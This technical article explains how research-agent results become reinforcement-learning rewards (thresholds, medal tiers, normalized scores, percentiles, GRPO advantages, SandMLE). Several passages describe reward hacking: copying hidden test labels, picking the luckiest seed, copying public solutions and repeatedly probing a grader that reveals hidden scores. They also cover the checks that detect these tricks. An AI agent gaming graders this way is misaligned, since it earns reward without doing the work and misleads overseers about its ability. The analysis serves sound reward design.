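# Threshold rewards and continuous normalized scores for training AI research agents

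## How a research result becomes a training reward

A research agent is an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and submits a result that a grader can score. The result is usually one number in the task's own units, called the raw score, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the loss of a language model or the runtime of a piece of GPU code. To train the agent on such tasks, a developer has to convert the raw score into a reward, the quantity that training tries to increase. Conversions range from a single cutoff, such as rewarding only a gold medal, to a continuous scale defined by two reference scores.

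Reinforcement learning trains a model from rewards instead of worked examples. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a grader assigns it a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the better-rewarded ones more probable. When a chatbot answers a maths question, the rollout is one answer, but a research agent's rollout is much longer. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads the task, takes an action (usually writing or revising code), observes the output, and acts again until it submits or runs out of steps. A grader then scores the submission against a hidden test set. Any step may involve training a model from scratch, and on ordinary competition tasks Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds per code execution,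 so a rollout whose reward carries no information wastes a lot of computing time.

### Three formulas

Write $s$ for the raw score and $r$ for the reward, and suppose for now that higher scores are better. A threshold reward pays in full once the score reaches a cutoff $c$, and nothing below it:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tiered reward has several cutoffs $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each with a weight $w_i$, and adds up the weights of the cutoffs that the score has passed:

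$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \,\mathbb{1}[s \ge c_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. Zhou and colleagues use this form with medal cutoffs. They also add some validity credit, which is reward for running without error or producing a gradable submission, whatever its quality.

A continuous normalized score has no steps. It rescales the raw score so that two reference scores, the anchors, land on 0 and 1:

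$$r = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The lower anchor might be the score of the starting code the agent receives, and the upper anchor an expert's score. A reward of 0.5 then means the agent scored halfway between the two, and a reward above 1 means it beat the expert.

If lower scores are better, the inequalities in the threshold and tiered formulas flip. The normalized formula needs no change, because its numerator and denominator switch sign together. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists cutoffs for 21 competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model and the top of the leaderboard earns medals. In one competition, entrants identify who wrote spooky stories. The median entry has an error of 0.4188, and gold requires 0.1651. With these anchors, an entry at the bronze cutoff of 0.2938 gets $(-0.1250)/(-0.2537)$,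 or 0.49.

### Four rollouts on one task

In another competition from the same table, "Detecting Insults in Social Commentary", entrants build a classifier that flags insulting comments, and higher scores are better. The cutoffs are 0.7784 for the median, 0.7911 for bronze, 0.8231 for silver and 0.8332 for gold. Suppose an agent's four training rollouts score 0.70, 0.775, 0.80 and 0.83. The rewards below are calculated with a weight of 0.25 on each of the four cutoffs for the tiered formula, and with the median and gold scores as anchors for the normalized one.

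| Raw score | Gold only | Tiered | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −1.43 |
| 0.775 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The gold-only reward is zero for all four results, even though the best missed the medal by about 0.003. The tiered reward separates them into three levels, with 0.70 and 0.775 at the same level because both are below the median. The continuous scale gives each result a different reward.

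A single threshold can still be informative. If the developer had set it at bronze, two rollouts would have passed and two would have failed, and an even split is about as informative as a yes-or-no reward gets. Tiers help only when their cutoffs differ enough. In the table's competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, the gold, silver and bronze cutoffs are all 1.0000 and the median is 0.9991, so a four-tier reward would work almost like a single threshold.

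### From reward to advantage

Training algorithms usually first convert the reward into an advantage, which is how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. Training then makes the rollout's actions more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

The awkward part is the "expected". Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict it, typically one of about the same size as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO runs several rollouts of the same task and takes their average as the expectation. For a group of $n$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

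$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with five answers to a maths problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.6, so the right answers land above it and the wrong ones below, and after the division the advantages come to about +0.82 and −1.22.

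GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in a rollout. If a research agent makes one excellent decision and nineteen poor ones but still gets a high score, GRPO reinforces all twenty equally. Changing the shape of the final reward doesn't fix this, because it only affects how whole rollouts compare with each other.

The table below shows the advantages for the four insult classifiers. The last column shows a normalized score that the developer has clipped by setting every negative reward to zero.

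| Raw score | Gold only | Tiered | Normalized | Normalized, clipped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.96 | −1.58 | −0.87 |
| 0.775 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.03 | −0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.12 | 1.57 |

With the gold-only reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid the error by setting a small minimum for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) does, and the advantages are then zero. The task's four rollouts therefore contribute nothing to the update.

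On the continuous scale, the rollout at 0.775 has an advantage of almost zero, because the poor result at 0.70 lowers the mean to about 0.775. The tiered reward gives it the same negative advantage as the much worse rollout at 0.70.

### How often a group carries any signal

A threshold reward produces a useful group only when some rollouts pass and others fail. The chance of that is easy to work out. Let each rollout pass with probability $p$, independently of the others, as is reasonable for repeated samples from one model on one task. All $n$ pass with probability $p^n$. All $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Whatever remains is the chance of a mixed group:

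$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent wins gold in 2% of its rollouts, the chance that a group of four is mixed, with at least one gold and at least one miss, is $1 - 0.02^4 - 0.98^4$, or 7.8%, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted. A group needs 35 rollouts of the same task to have an even chance of being mixed. If each rollout ran code in twenty steps, and each step took the 196 seconds that Zhou and colleagues measured, one such group would need about 38 hours of execution. Developers can spread that time over many machines, but they still have to pay for it.

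A reward is sparse when it is the same for nearly all attempts, so the model learns little from them. Zhou and colleagues also use "sparsity" for a different problem, where the reward arrives only at the end of a long rollout. A continuous score can arrive just as late and still differ between rollouts.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, study the complement of this formula, which gives the rate of "silent" groups, those that yield no signal. They applied it to 215,608 maths problems with existing records of how often a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, found the answer in 64 tries. By the formula, 59% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of four, 44% with groups of eight, and 17% even with groups of 64. Drawing groups directly from the recorded tries gave 59% and 43% for the two smaller sizes, so the independence assumption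 works well at those sizes. About 11% of the problems stay silent at any group size because the model solved them either every time or never.

Their data also show that an agent that always passes provides as little training signal as one that never does. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and samples replacements. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, this method learned fastest on the hardest problems but needed 3.5 times the samples. That is tolerable when a sample is a page of algebra, but seems much less so when each one takes an afternoon of model training.

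With tiered rewards, a group of $n$ rollouts gives no signal only when every rollout lands on the same level, so the chance of signal is $1 - \sum_j q_j^n$, where $q_j$ is the chance that a rollout lands on level $j$. Suppose the same agent, with its 2% gold rate, reaches silver but not gold 8% of the time, bronze 15%, above the median but short of bronze 15%, and lower 60%. A group of four then gives signal 87% of the time. Most of that signal is about getting past the median, and the formula can't show whether learning to do that leads to gold.

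### Why moving the anchors can change nothing

Developers of a normalized score have to pick its anchors, but with plain GRPO the choice has no effect within a single group.

Replace every reward $r_i$ in the group by $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $a \cdot \text{mean} + b$. The standard deviation becomes $a \cdot \text{std}$, since a shift leaves the spread alone. So

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \cdot \text{mean} + b)}{a \cdot \text{std}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}} = A_i$$

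*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) checks the result numerically on fixed groups of responses. *ViRA* (2026) adds that $a$ and $b$ may differ from group to group, so each task can have its own anchors. Normalizing is a shift and a rescaling, so the "Normalized" column in the table of advantages holds for raw scores too, and for any pair of anchors, provided the reference is better than the start.

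The same algebra applies to tiers. If the rollouts in a group reach only two levels, say bronze and silver, their rewards are a shifted and scaled copy of 0 and 1, so the advantages are the same whatever weights the developer chose. The weights matter only when a group contains three or more levels.

The result holds only if the transformation is a straight line. Clipping is the most common case where it fails. The clipped column differs from the unclipped one because every score below the lower anchor becomes the same value, so the anchor's position determines which rollouts are affected. Taking a logarithm or square root of the score also changes the advantages, as does replacing the score with its leaderboard percentile, the share of human competition entries that a submission beats. The floor under the standard deviation creates another small exception, because the scale of the rewards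 affects the advantages when their spread is below the floor.

Adding other reward terms is the subtler way to lose the invariance. *MO-GRPO* shows that when a reward has several terms, rescaling one of them can reverse which output ranks higher. Suppose the rollout that scored 0.80 also earns 0.3 for tidy formatting and the one that scored 0.83 earns none. With the median and gold as anchors, their total rewards are 0.69 and 0.94, so the better classifier ranks higher. With anchors at 0.5 and 1.0, the totals are 0.90 and 0.66, so the worse classifier ranks higher even though neither rollout has changed.

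Validity credit can determine a group's entire training signal, even when its weight is small. If no rollout wins a medal, the medal part of the reward is constant, and any remaining variation comes from the small terms. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales that variation up to full size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that in groups where every attempt fails, the weight on a small added reward can cancel out of the advantage. For example, if no rollout in a group wins a medal and one crashes, the advantage comes entirely from validity credit, and lowering its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would not weaken the effect.

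### When the anchors do matter

Some training methods don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", whose advantage is only $r_i - \text{mean}$. According to the paper, dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight in the update, because their results are nearly unanimous and so have a small spread.

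The objection is sound but easy to overstate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a group of eight split seven to one as the place where the formula "shouts loudest". That is true of the one rollout that differs from the rest, whose advantage has size 2.65, against 1 in an even split, but not of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that for yes-or-no rewards with $k$ passes out of $n$, GRPO's update equals $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$ times the contrast between passing and failing rollouts. That factor is 0.33 for the seven-to-one group and 0.5 for the even one. Without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits, it would be 0.11 and 0.25. So GRPO still gives even splits the most weight, but it reduces the weight of lopsided groups less than Dr. GRPO does. That may well be useful on hard research tasks, where success is rare.

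Without the division, the distance between the anchors affects the size of the updates, but subtracting the mean still cancels any shift. When a task's anchors are close together, small changes in score produce large changes in reward. The updates are therefore larger, and the task has more influence on training than one whose anchors are far apart. For the insult task, anchors at the median and gold scores are 0.0548 apart. Anchors at 0.5 and 1.0 would shrink the same updates ninefold.

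In the cactus competition, the median and gold scores are only 0.0009 apart, so normalized scores can be very negative. Fang and colleagues report one agent that scored 0.943, which normalizes to −62, and another that scored 0.495, which normalizes to −560. In a batch of tasks whose rewards mostly lie between 0 and 1, a single rollout like these would outweigh all the others, so developers who drop the per-group division have good reason to clip rewards.

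One compromise is to divide every advantage in the batch by the same number. *ViRA* points out that this cancels a change of scale shared by all tasks, but not one that differs from task to task. Anchors differ by task, so they still affect how much each task counts. Someone therefore has to decide how much progress on insult detection is worth a given amount on author identification.

### Noise between near-equal scores

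Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem, mostly for continuous scores. Suppose the agent's four rollouts all used the same method and differ only by the random seed, with scores of 0.8009, 0.8010, 0.8012 and 0.8013. The advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. These reflect luck, yet they are as large as the advantages in the earlier group, whose scores spanned 0.13 points.

*ViRA* gives an extreme case of this. If one rollout in a group of twelve scores below the other eleven, which are tied, its advantage is −3.32 however small the gap. A plainly wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right has an advantage of only −1.

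The practical harm depends on how noisy the rewards are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the standard deviation improved results where the rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with exact yes-or-no grading. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a more severe case from recommender systems, where the reward was the fraction of people who had named an item. An item named by one person out of forty could earn the same advantage as an item named by all forty, and one training run with such rewards diverged. A second model, trained with an extra control on output length, did not diverge, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

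Research scores are probably relatively noisy, since retraining a model with a new seed changes its accuracy slightly. Tiers offer some protection from this noise. The four near-equal scores all fall between bronze and silver, so they earn the same reward and the group correctly provides no training signal. But tiers don't help when scores fall on either side of a threshold. Scores of 0.7910 and 0.7912 differ by as little as those four do, yet they earn different rewards because the bronze threshold lies between them.

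### Sparsity, exploration, stopping and Goodhart pressure

Four questions apply to any reward based on a research result. How often does a group of rollouts provide a training signal? Which kinds of attempt does the reward encourage? What does the agent gain by continuing after it reaches a cutoff? How strongly does the reward encourage the agent to exploit flaws in the measure?

Most questions about sparsity can be answered with the formulas above and an estimate of the pass rate. The estimate has to be for the agent in training at its current stage, because a cutoff that is far too hard in the first week may be trivial by the tenth.

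A high threshold can encourage exploration by favouring a risky method that a continuous score would discourage, provided the agent happens to succeed with it at least once. For example, a safe method might always score 0.80 on the insult task, while a risky one scores 0.84 one time in five and 0.70 otherwise. The risky method averages 0.728, so a continuous score favours the safe one. The tiered reward does too, giving the safe method 0.5 and the risky one an average of 0.2. The gold-only reward favours the risky method, giving it 0.2 on average and the safe one nothing.

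A threshold reward gives an agent no reason to improve a submission that already passes. On insult detection, Fang and colleagues' system scored 0.936, and two other agents in their table scored 0.884 and 0.852. All three beat the gold cutoff of 0.8332, so a gold-only reward treats them as equal. If further work carries any risk of breaking a passing submission, the best policy under that reward is to stop and submit at 0.8333.

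Goodhart pressure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the push to raise a measure in ways that do not improve what it was meant to measure. An example is an agent trying fifty random seeds and submitting the luckiest. Reward hacking is obtaining reward by exploiting the grader or the task set-up instead of doing the intended work, for instance by copying hidden test labels found on disk. Both get easier to learn when the reward keeps rising with the score. For example, four rollouts might score 0.70, 0.775, 0.84 and 1.0, where the 0.84 is a gold medal earned honestly and the 1.0 comes from copied labels. The gold-only reward gives both of these rollouts an advantage of 1, while the continuous scale gives 1.55 to the one with copied labels and 0.10 to the honest one.

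## Kaggle medals and leaderboard percentiles

The medal cutoffs in the examples above come from MLE-bench, a benchmark OpenAI released to measure how well AI agents do machine learning engineering. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with the 5,673 completed competitions on Kaggle, dropped the community-run ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. Each test consists of the competition's description, its data, a grading program and a snapshot of the final leaderboard. An agent gets 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. The grading program scores the file and computes where it would have placed on the leaderboard.

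Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually holding out 10% as a new test set, so agents and humans are scored on different test data. They checked that a sample submission scored about the same on both test sets, and they expect scores to be comparable, "especially on average". Comparability on average is less reassuring for medal cutoffs, where a difference in the third decimal place can determine whether an agent wins a medal.

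### Medals and the size of the field

Kaggle's medal rules depend on how many teams entered, and MLE-bench applies them to all 75 competitions, including some that never awarded medals.

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

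The insult competition had 50 teams, so fifth place was enough for gold. A competition on classifying toxic comments had 4,539 teams, and gold went to the top 19, or about 0.4% of the field. Chan and colleagues say the sliding scale is meant to make a given medal reflect a similar level of achievement in every competition. That presumably works if large fields contain many casual entrants.

The medal rules fix ranks, but the scores at those ranks can be close together or far apart. In "Random Acts of Pizza", entrants predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. Fang and colleagues list the silver cutoff as 0.7648 and the gold cutoff as 0.9791. With 462 teams, those are the scores of 50th and 10th place, so an agent at the silver cutoff can improve by 0.21 without reaching gold. Such a large gap over forty places suggests that the leaders may have found something other than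 a better model, perhaps a leak in the data, though the cutoffs alone don't show whether they did.

The cactus competition has the opposite problem. Of its 1,221 teams, 150 scored a perfect 1.0000. Gold extends to 12th place, silver to 61st and bronze to 122nd. All three cutoffs fall within the 150-way tie, so every medal requires a perfect score.

### Medal rates since 2024

MLE-bench's main metric is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. The best system in 2024, which combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its code, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. More than half of those medals were gold (9.4% of attempts, against 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze), so fewer attempts fell into the lower tiers than one might expect. Another 53% of attempts produced a valid submission that did not beat the median human entry, and a reward based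 on medals would give those attempts the same reward as a crash.

Rates have risen a lot since then. In March 2026, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared its agent with nine others on a 30-competition subset. The subset has a smaller share of easy competitions than the full benchmark (5 of 30, against 22 of 75), so easier competitions probably don't explain the rise. The table gives results after 24 hours for four of the systems.

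| System | Any medal | Silver or gold | Gold | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CobraAgent | 78.9% | 53.3% | 16.7% | 72.7 |
| AIRA2 (with Gemini 3.1) | 72.2% | 65.6% | 41.1% | 81.5 |
| PiEvolve | 54.4% | 50.0% | 27.8% | 54.1 |
| MARS | 54.4% | 44.4% | 18.9% | 60.4 |

AIRA2 ran on eight GPUs and most of its rivals on one, so the comparison isn't equal on hardware. But it shows how much the choice of cutoff matters. CobraAgent comes first if any medal counts, but AIRA2 wins well over twice as many golds as CobraAgent. Given the standard errors, the gold gap is probably real, while the any-medal gap could be chance. PiEvolve and MARS tie on medals, but PiEvolve wins more golds and MARS has the higher percentile.

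### The same submissions under both measures

The most detailed comparison of medals with percentiles is in *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026). MLE-World is a model that predicts what a machine learning program will output, which lets an agent compare many candidate programs while running only a few. To justify their choice of metric, Ko and colleagues graded 306 final submissions by both medal and percentile. The submissions came from six search strategies, each run with three random seeds on 17 MLE-bench tasks, which gives 18 submissions per task. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the code, and a stronger agent would win more medals.

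| Competition | Teams | Golds (of 18) | Any medal (of 18) | Mean percentile, lowest to highest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 50 | 17 | 17 | 81.3–100.0 |
| Aerial cactus | 1,221 | 2 | 2 | 50.4–69.8 |
| Random acts of pizza | 462 | 0 | 14 | 68.2–87.7 |
| English text normalization | 261 | 0 | 1 | 2.9–53.9 |
| Spooky authors | 1,242 | 0 | 0 | 40.1–55.4 |
| Toxic comments | 4,539 | 0 | 0 | 7.0–20.8 |

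Twelve of the 17 tasks never yielded a gold medal, and nine of those never yielded any medal. The insult task accounted for 17 of the 31 golds. On the cactus task, a submission that scored 0.99996 won no medal, although it beat 87.7% of the field. A perfect score, 0.00004 higher, wins gold but beats the same 1,071 teams, so the percentile does not change.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how often a medal reward would give a training signal. The estimate uses the share of each task's 18 submissions that won gold, or any medal, as the success rate in the previous section's formula for mixed groups. With groups of eight rollouts spread evenly over the 17 tasks, a gold-only reward would give a signal in about 21% of groups, and a reward for any medal in about 34%. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because a task with no golds in 18 attempts may still have a nonzero chance of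 one. A percentile reward would give some signal in nearly any group with at least one valid submission.

Ranking agents by gold medals can also reverse their order by mean percentile. The plain AIDE agent won gold in 11.8% of its runs, twice the rate of Fusion, a strategy that merges several candidate programs into one. But Fusion had the higher mean percentile, 47.2 against 36.9. The difference in gold medals is weak evidence because it is only six against three, and a single run changes the rate by two percentage points.

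Roughly eight of the ten points in the percentile gap between Fusion and the plain agent come from Fusion producing a gradable file more often. Ko and colleagues give an invalid submission a percentile of zero, and the plain agent had 11 invalid runs out of 51, against 2 for Fusion. Among valid submissions, the mean percentile was 47.0 for the plain agent and 49.1 for Fusion. In a later set of 12-hour runs, Fusion's lead was 2.1 points with a standard error of 3.1. Because invalid submissions score zero, a percentile reward gives credit for validity even without a separate term for it. A valid submission that beats 30% of the field earns 0.3 from a percentile reward and nothing from a medal reward.

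### Noise at a cutoff

Ko and colleagues cite Hambardzumyan and colleagues for the claim that medal cutoffs amplify noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the claim to *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). That paper studies whether agents do better when their early ideas are more varied, using 11,000 runs on MLE-bench. It measures variety as the entropy of the model types in an agent's first five ideas, which is higher when the ideas are spread over more types. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. In a controlled experiment on 22 tasks, performance fell when the prompts asked for similar ideas instead of different ones. A difference in medal rates can come from a handful of runs near a cutoff, but Audran-Reiss and colleagues report that the finding also held on metrics other than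 medals.

A medal cutoff can amplify real differences between methods along with noise. In the insult task, gold requires a score of 0.8332. Suppose that a classifier's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.005 when it is retrained with new seeds, and that one method averages 0.8312 and another 0.8352. If the noise is normally distributed, the first wins gold 34% of the time and the second 66%. Luck decides many individual medals, but a difference of 0.004 in average score becomes a difference of 31 percentage points in gold rate.

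The two effects nearly cancel. For a small gap centred on the cutoff, it takes about 1.6 times as many runs (exactly $\pi/2$) to detect the gap from medals as from scores, which is tolerable. Medals lose much more information far from the cutoff. An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.81 has made more than twice as much progress, but its gold rate stays practically zero. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also note that an agent can climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task without any change in its medal rate.

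### HumanRank

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, rejected medals as too coarse for training. MLE-Dojo is a collection of more than 200 Kaggle competitions, 150 of them intended for training agents, and its reward is a leaderboard percentile called HumanRank. If a submission would place at position $p$ among $N$ entries, its score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{p}{N}$$

Kaggle competitions usually have two leaderboards. Entrants see the public one during the competition, but the final result comes from the private one, which uses different test data. Qiang and colleagues average the scores from the two. A submission that places 120th of 1,000 on the public leaderboard and 80th of 1,000 on the private one scores 0.88 and 0.92, so its reward is 0.90. Chan and colleagues use only the private leaderboard for MLE-bench, because they found that some entrants had overfitted to the public one.

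On a single leaderboard, HumanRank is a tiered reward rather than a continuous one, with a tier for every human entry, each worth $1/N$. The steps are 0.02 in a field of 50 and about 0.0002 in a field of 4,539. Qiang and colleagues describe a higher raw score as always giving a higher HumanRank. That is slightly too strong, since an improvement that overtakes nobody leaves HumanRank unchanged. HumanRank also depends on how ties are ranked. A perfect score on the cactus task earns 0.999 if all the tied teams share first place, and 0.877 if the agent ranks last among them.

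Hambardzumyan and colleagues use a slightly different formula, $(N-R)/(N-1)$ for rank $R$, which gives first place exactly 1 before they multiply by 100. On a single leaderboard, this is HumanRank multiplied by the constant $N/(N-1)$, so the two formulas would train an agent identically under GRPO.

With percentiles, the reward for an improvement depends on how many humans scored in that range. Ko and colleagues warn about this using the English text normalization task, where an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. That jump is more reasonable than the accuracies suggest, because the error rate falls from 3.6% to 1.0%, which most engineers would call a large improvement. On the pizza task, moving from the silver cutoff to the gold cutoff raises the score by 0.21 but passes only forty teams, or about 9 percentile points.

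Where human scores are evenly spread, percentiles behave much like a normalized score. On the insult task, moving from the median to bronze requires a score improvement of 0.0127 and gains about 10 percentile points. Moving from bronze to silver requires 0.0320 more and gains 20 points, and moving from silver to gold requires another 0.0101 and gains 10. The relationship is close enough to linear that the choice between the two scales would hardly matter for rollouts in this range.

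A percentile compares a score with every entry on the leaderboard, so a single outlier barely changes it. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) instead rescales each score between the worst and best human entries. One extremely bad entry can then widen the range so much that all the serious submissions score near the top.

The percentile scale stops at the best human entry. On the insult task, one of Ko and colleagues' strategies averaged the 100th percentile, so all three of its runs topped the leaderboard. When every rollout in a group reaches the 100th percentile, the group gives no training signal, and the agent earns no more reward by improving further. This will happen more often as agents get better, particularly on older competitions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have more recent technology than the original entrants did, and Fang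 and colleagues criticise the human baselines as outdated for the same reason.

### What survives when the medal becomes a reward

Medals are a good way to report results. Most people understand what a gold medal means without knowing anything about log loss. Medals are also tied to a demanding level of human achievement. When Chan and colleagues checked, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. Counting medals also makes competitions comparable when their metrics, such as accuracy and error rate, can't be meaningfully averaged.

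Medals are easy to interpret, which helps developers monitor a training run but doesn't help the training algorithm, since it only uses the reward's numerical value. Developers can keep this benefit by reporting medal rates while training on a different reward.

Medal rewards keep part of the link to human achievement. A gold cutoff marks a level of performance that somebody wanted, and using it stops a developer from declaring success at an arbitrary score. But a single cutoff needs to be close to the agent's current level, and one that human entrants set years ago will be close only by luck. Developers who train on medals therefore tend to add lower tiers, as Zhou and colleagues do.

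The strongest argument for medals is that they are comparable across tasks, since training on many tasks at once needs rewards of similar size. However, percentiles are comparable too, and GRPO already rescales rewards within each group. Medals are also less comparable than the medal rules are meant to make them. Ko and colleagues' agents won gold in 17 of 18 attempts at the insult task but in none of 18 at the toxic comment task, a closely related problem with many more competitors.

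An agent can also win a medal by copying, since many winning solutions are public. Chan and colleagues therefore disqualify any attempt whose code is more than 60% similar to one of the competition's top notebooks, and they use a language model to check agents' logs for other rule-breaking. Developers who use medals as a reward need similar checks in the grader, or training will reinforce copied solutions along with original ones.

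Percentile rewards keep most of the protection that a gold-only reward gave in the earlier example with copied test labels. Normalizing with the median and gold scores as anchors gives the honest gold medallist a reward of 1.12 and the cheating rollout 4.04. With percentiles, the honest rollout gets at least 0.90 and the cheating one at most 1. If the rollout at 0.70 beats a quarter of the leaderboard, the GRPO advantages are about 0.8 for the honest rollout and 1.1 for the cheating one, compared with 0.10 and 1.55 on the normalized scale.

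## SandMLE and training on medal tiers

In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues at Meta published a direct test of medal tiers as a training reward. Their system, SandMLE, trains agents with GRPO on small synthetic competitions that have medal cutoffs but no human entrants. They evaluate the agents on MLE-bench-Lite, 22 real competitions that are among the easiest in MLE-bench.

### Cheaper rollouts

Code runs slowly on ordinary competition tasks mainly because the datasets are large. The 60 MLE-bench tasks that Zhou and colleagues started from average about 4.09 million samples each. Cutting down a real dataset would break its fixed test set and make the leaderboard scores meaningless, so they had language models write new tasks.

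One model reduces a real task to an abstract description, moves it to a new subject, adds noise and invents a hidden rule that determines the labels. Other models write the program that generates the data, the grader and the task description. In one case, a competition on recognising animal species became a task of classifying road damage in 147 blurred photographs.

Of 1,200 candidate tasks, 912 passed the automatic checks. Zhou and colleagues trained on 848 of them and kept 64 for validation. Each task has 50 to 200 samples, and code takes an average of 14.3 seconds to run, compared with 196 seconds on the original tasks. SandMLE uses GRPO groups of four rollouts with up to 20 steps each. If all 80 steps ran code, a group would need about 19 minutes of execution time instead of 4.4 hours.

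SandMLE trains quickly, but it leaves a whole rollout out of the update if code runs for more than 90 seconds. The agent therefore never learns from experiments that take several minutes, although the final evaluation allows four hours per execution.

### Cutoffs without a leaderboard

SandMLE has no human entrants to rank against, so it sets its cutoffs by running baseline methods of increasing strength. In the prompt's example, the "median" cutoff is the score of a program that always predicts the most common label. Bronze is the score of a linear regression, and silver is the score of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Gold is 0.90, because 10% of the labels are noise. The data-generating program computes the cutoffs on the task's own test set.

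Unlike Kaggle's, these cutoffs don't depend on how many people entered or how good they were. An automatic check also rejects any task whose four cutoffs are not strictly ordered. The cactus competition, where all three medals require a perfect score, would fail that check. But the tier names are misleading, because passing the "median" may only mean beating a program that ignores its input. The check requires only the gold cutoff to beat a dummy submission of random predictions, so random guesses could pass the lower tiers.

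Small test sets make the cutoffs noisy. For tabular tasks, the prompt specifies a test set about a fifth the size of the training set. A task with 150 rows would have about 25 test rows, so each correct prediction would be worth four percentage points of accuracy. The silver and bronze cutoffs could differ by one correct prediction and still pass the check.

The agent also has instructions to grade its submission with a scoring tool and keep refining it until the score is satisfactory. If the tool runs the task's own grader, it returns the hidden test score and all four cutoffs. An agent could then gain reward through luck. For example, if it made ten submissions, each with a true accuracy of 70% and with errors independent of the others, the best score on 25 test rows would average about 83%. Successive submissions from one agent usually share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller.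 The reward also stops rising at gold, which limits the gain.

### The reward weights

SandMLE's reward is the sum of six terms and has a maximum of 1.0. The format term is the share of the agent's steps that correctly use the tags that mark its reasoning. The totals below assume a perfect format score.

| Level reached | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 | 0.4 |
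| Median | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bronze | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Silver | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gold | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues say they weight the higher tiers more heavily to "incentivize competitive performance". Bronze and silver each add more than the median tier, but gold adds only half as much as silver. The largest step is the 0.3 for validity.

The small weight on gold discourages risk. Suppose an agent has a silver submission, worth 0.9, and is considering a change that will produce either gold, worth 1.0, or a valid submission below the median, worth 0.4. The change raises the expected reward only if its chance of producing gold is greater than five in six. With a gold-only reward, any chance of gold would justify the change. An agent can avoid the risk by keeping a copy of the silver submission and restoring it if the change fails.

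GRPO makes the weights less important, since they cancel out in any group that reaches only two levels with equal format scores.

### Tiers against a gold-only reward

Zhou and colleagues used three sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. To test the tiers, they also trained each model with a reward of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold. The any-medal rate was 22.7% with tiers and 13.6% with the gold-only reward at 8B, 22.7% and 18.2% at 14B, and 27.3% and 13.6% at 30B. The table gives these results as counts out of 22 competitions and includes the untrained models.

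| Model | Training | Valid | Above median | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B | Gold only | 13 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B | Tiered | 14 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
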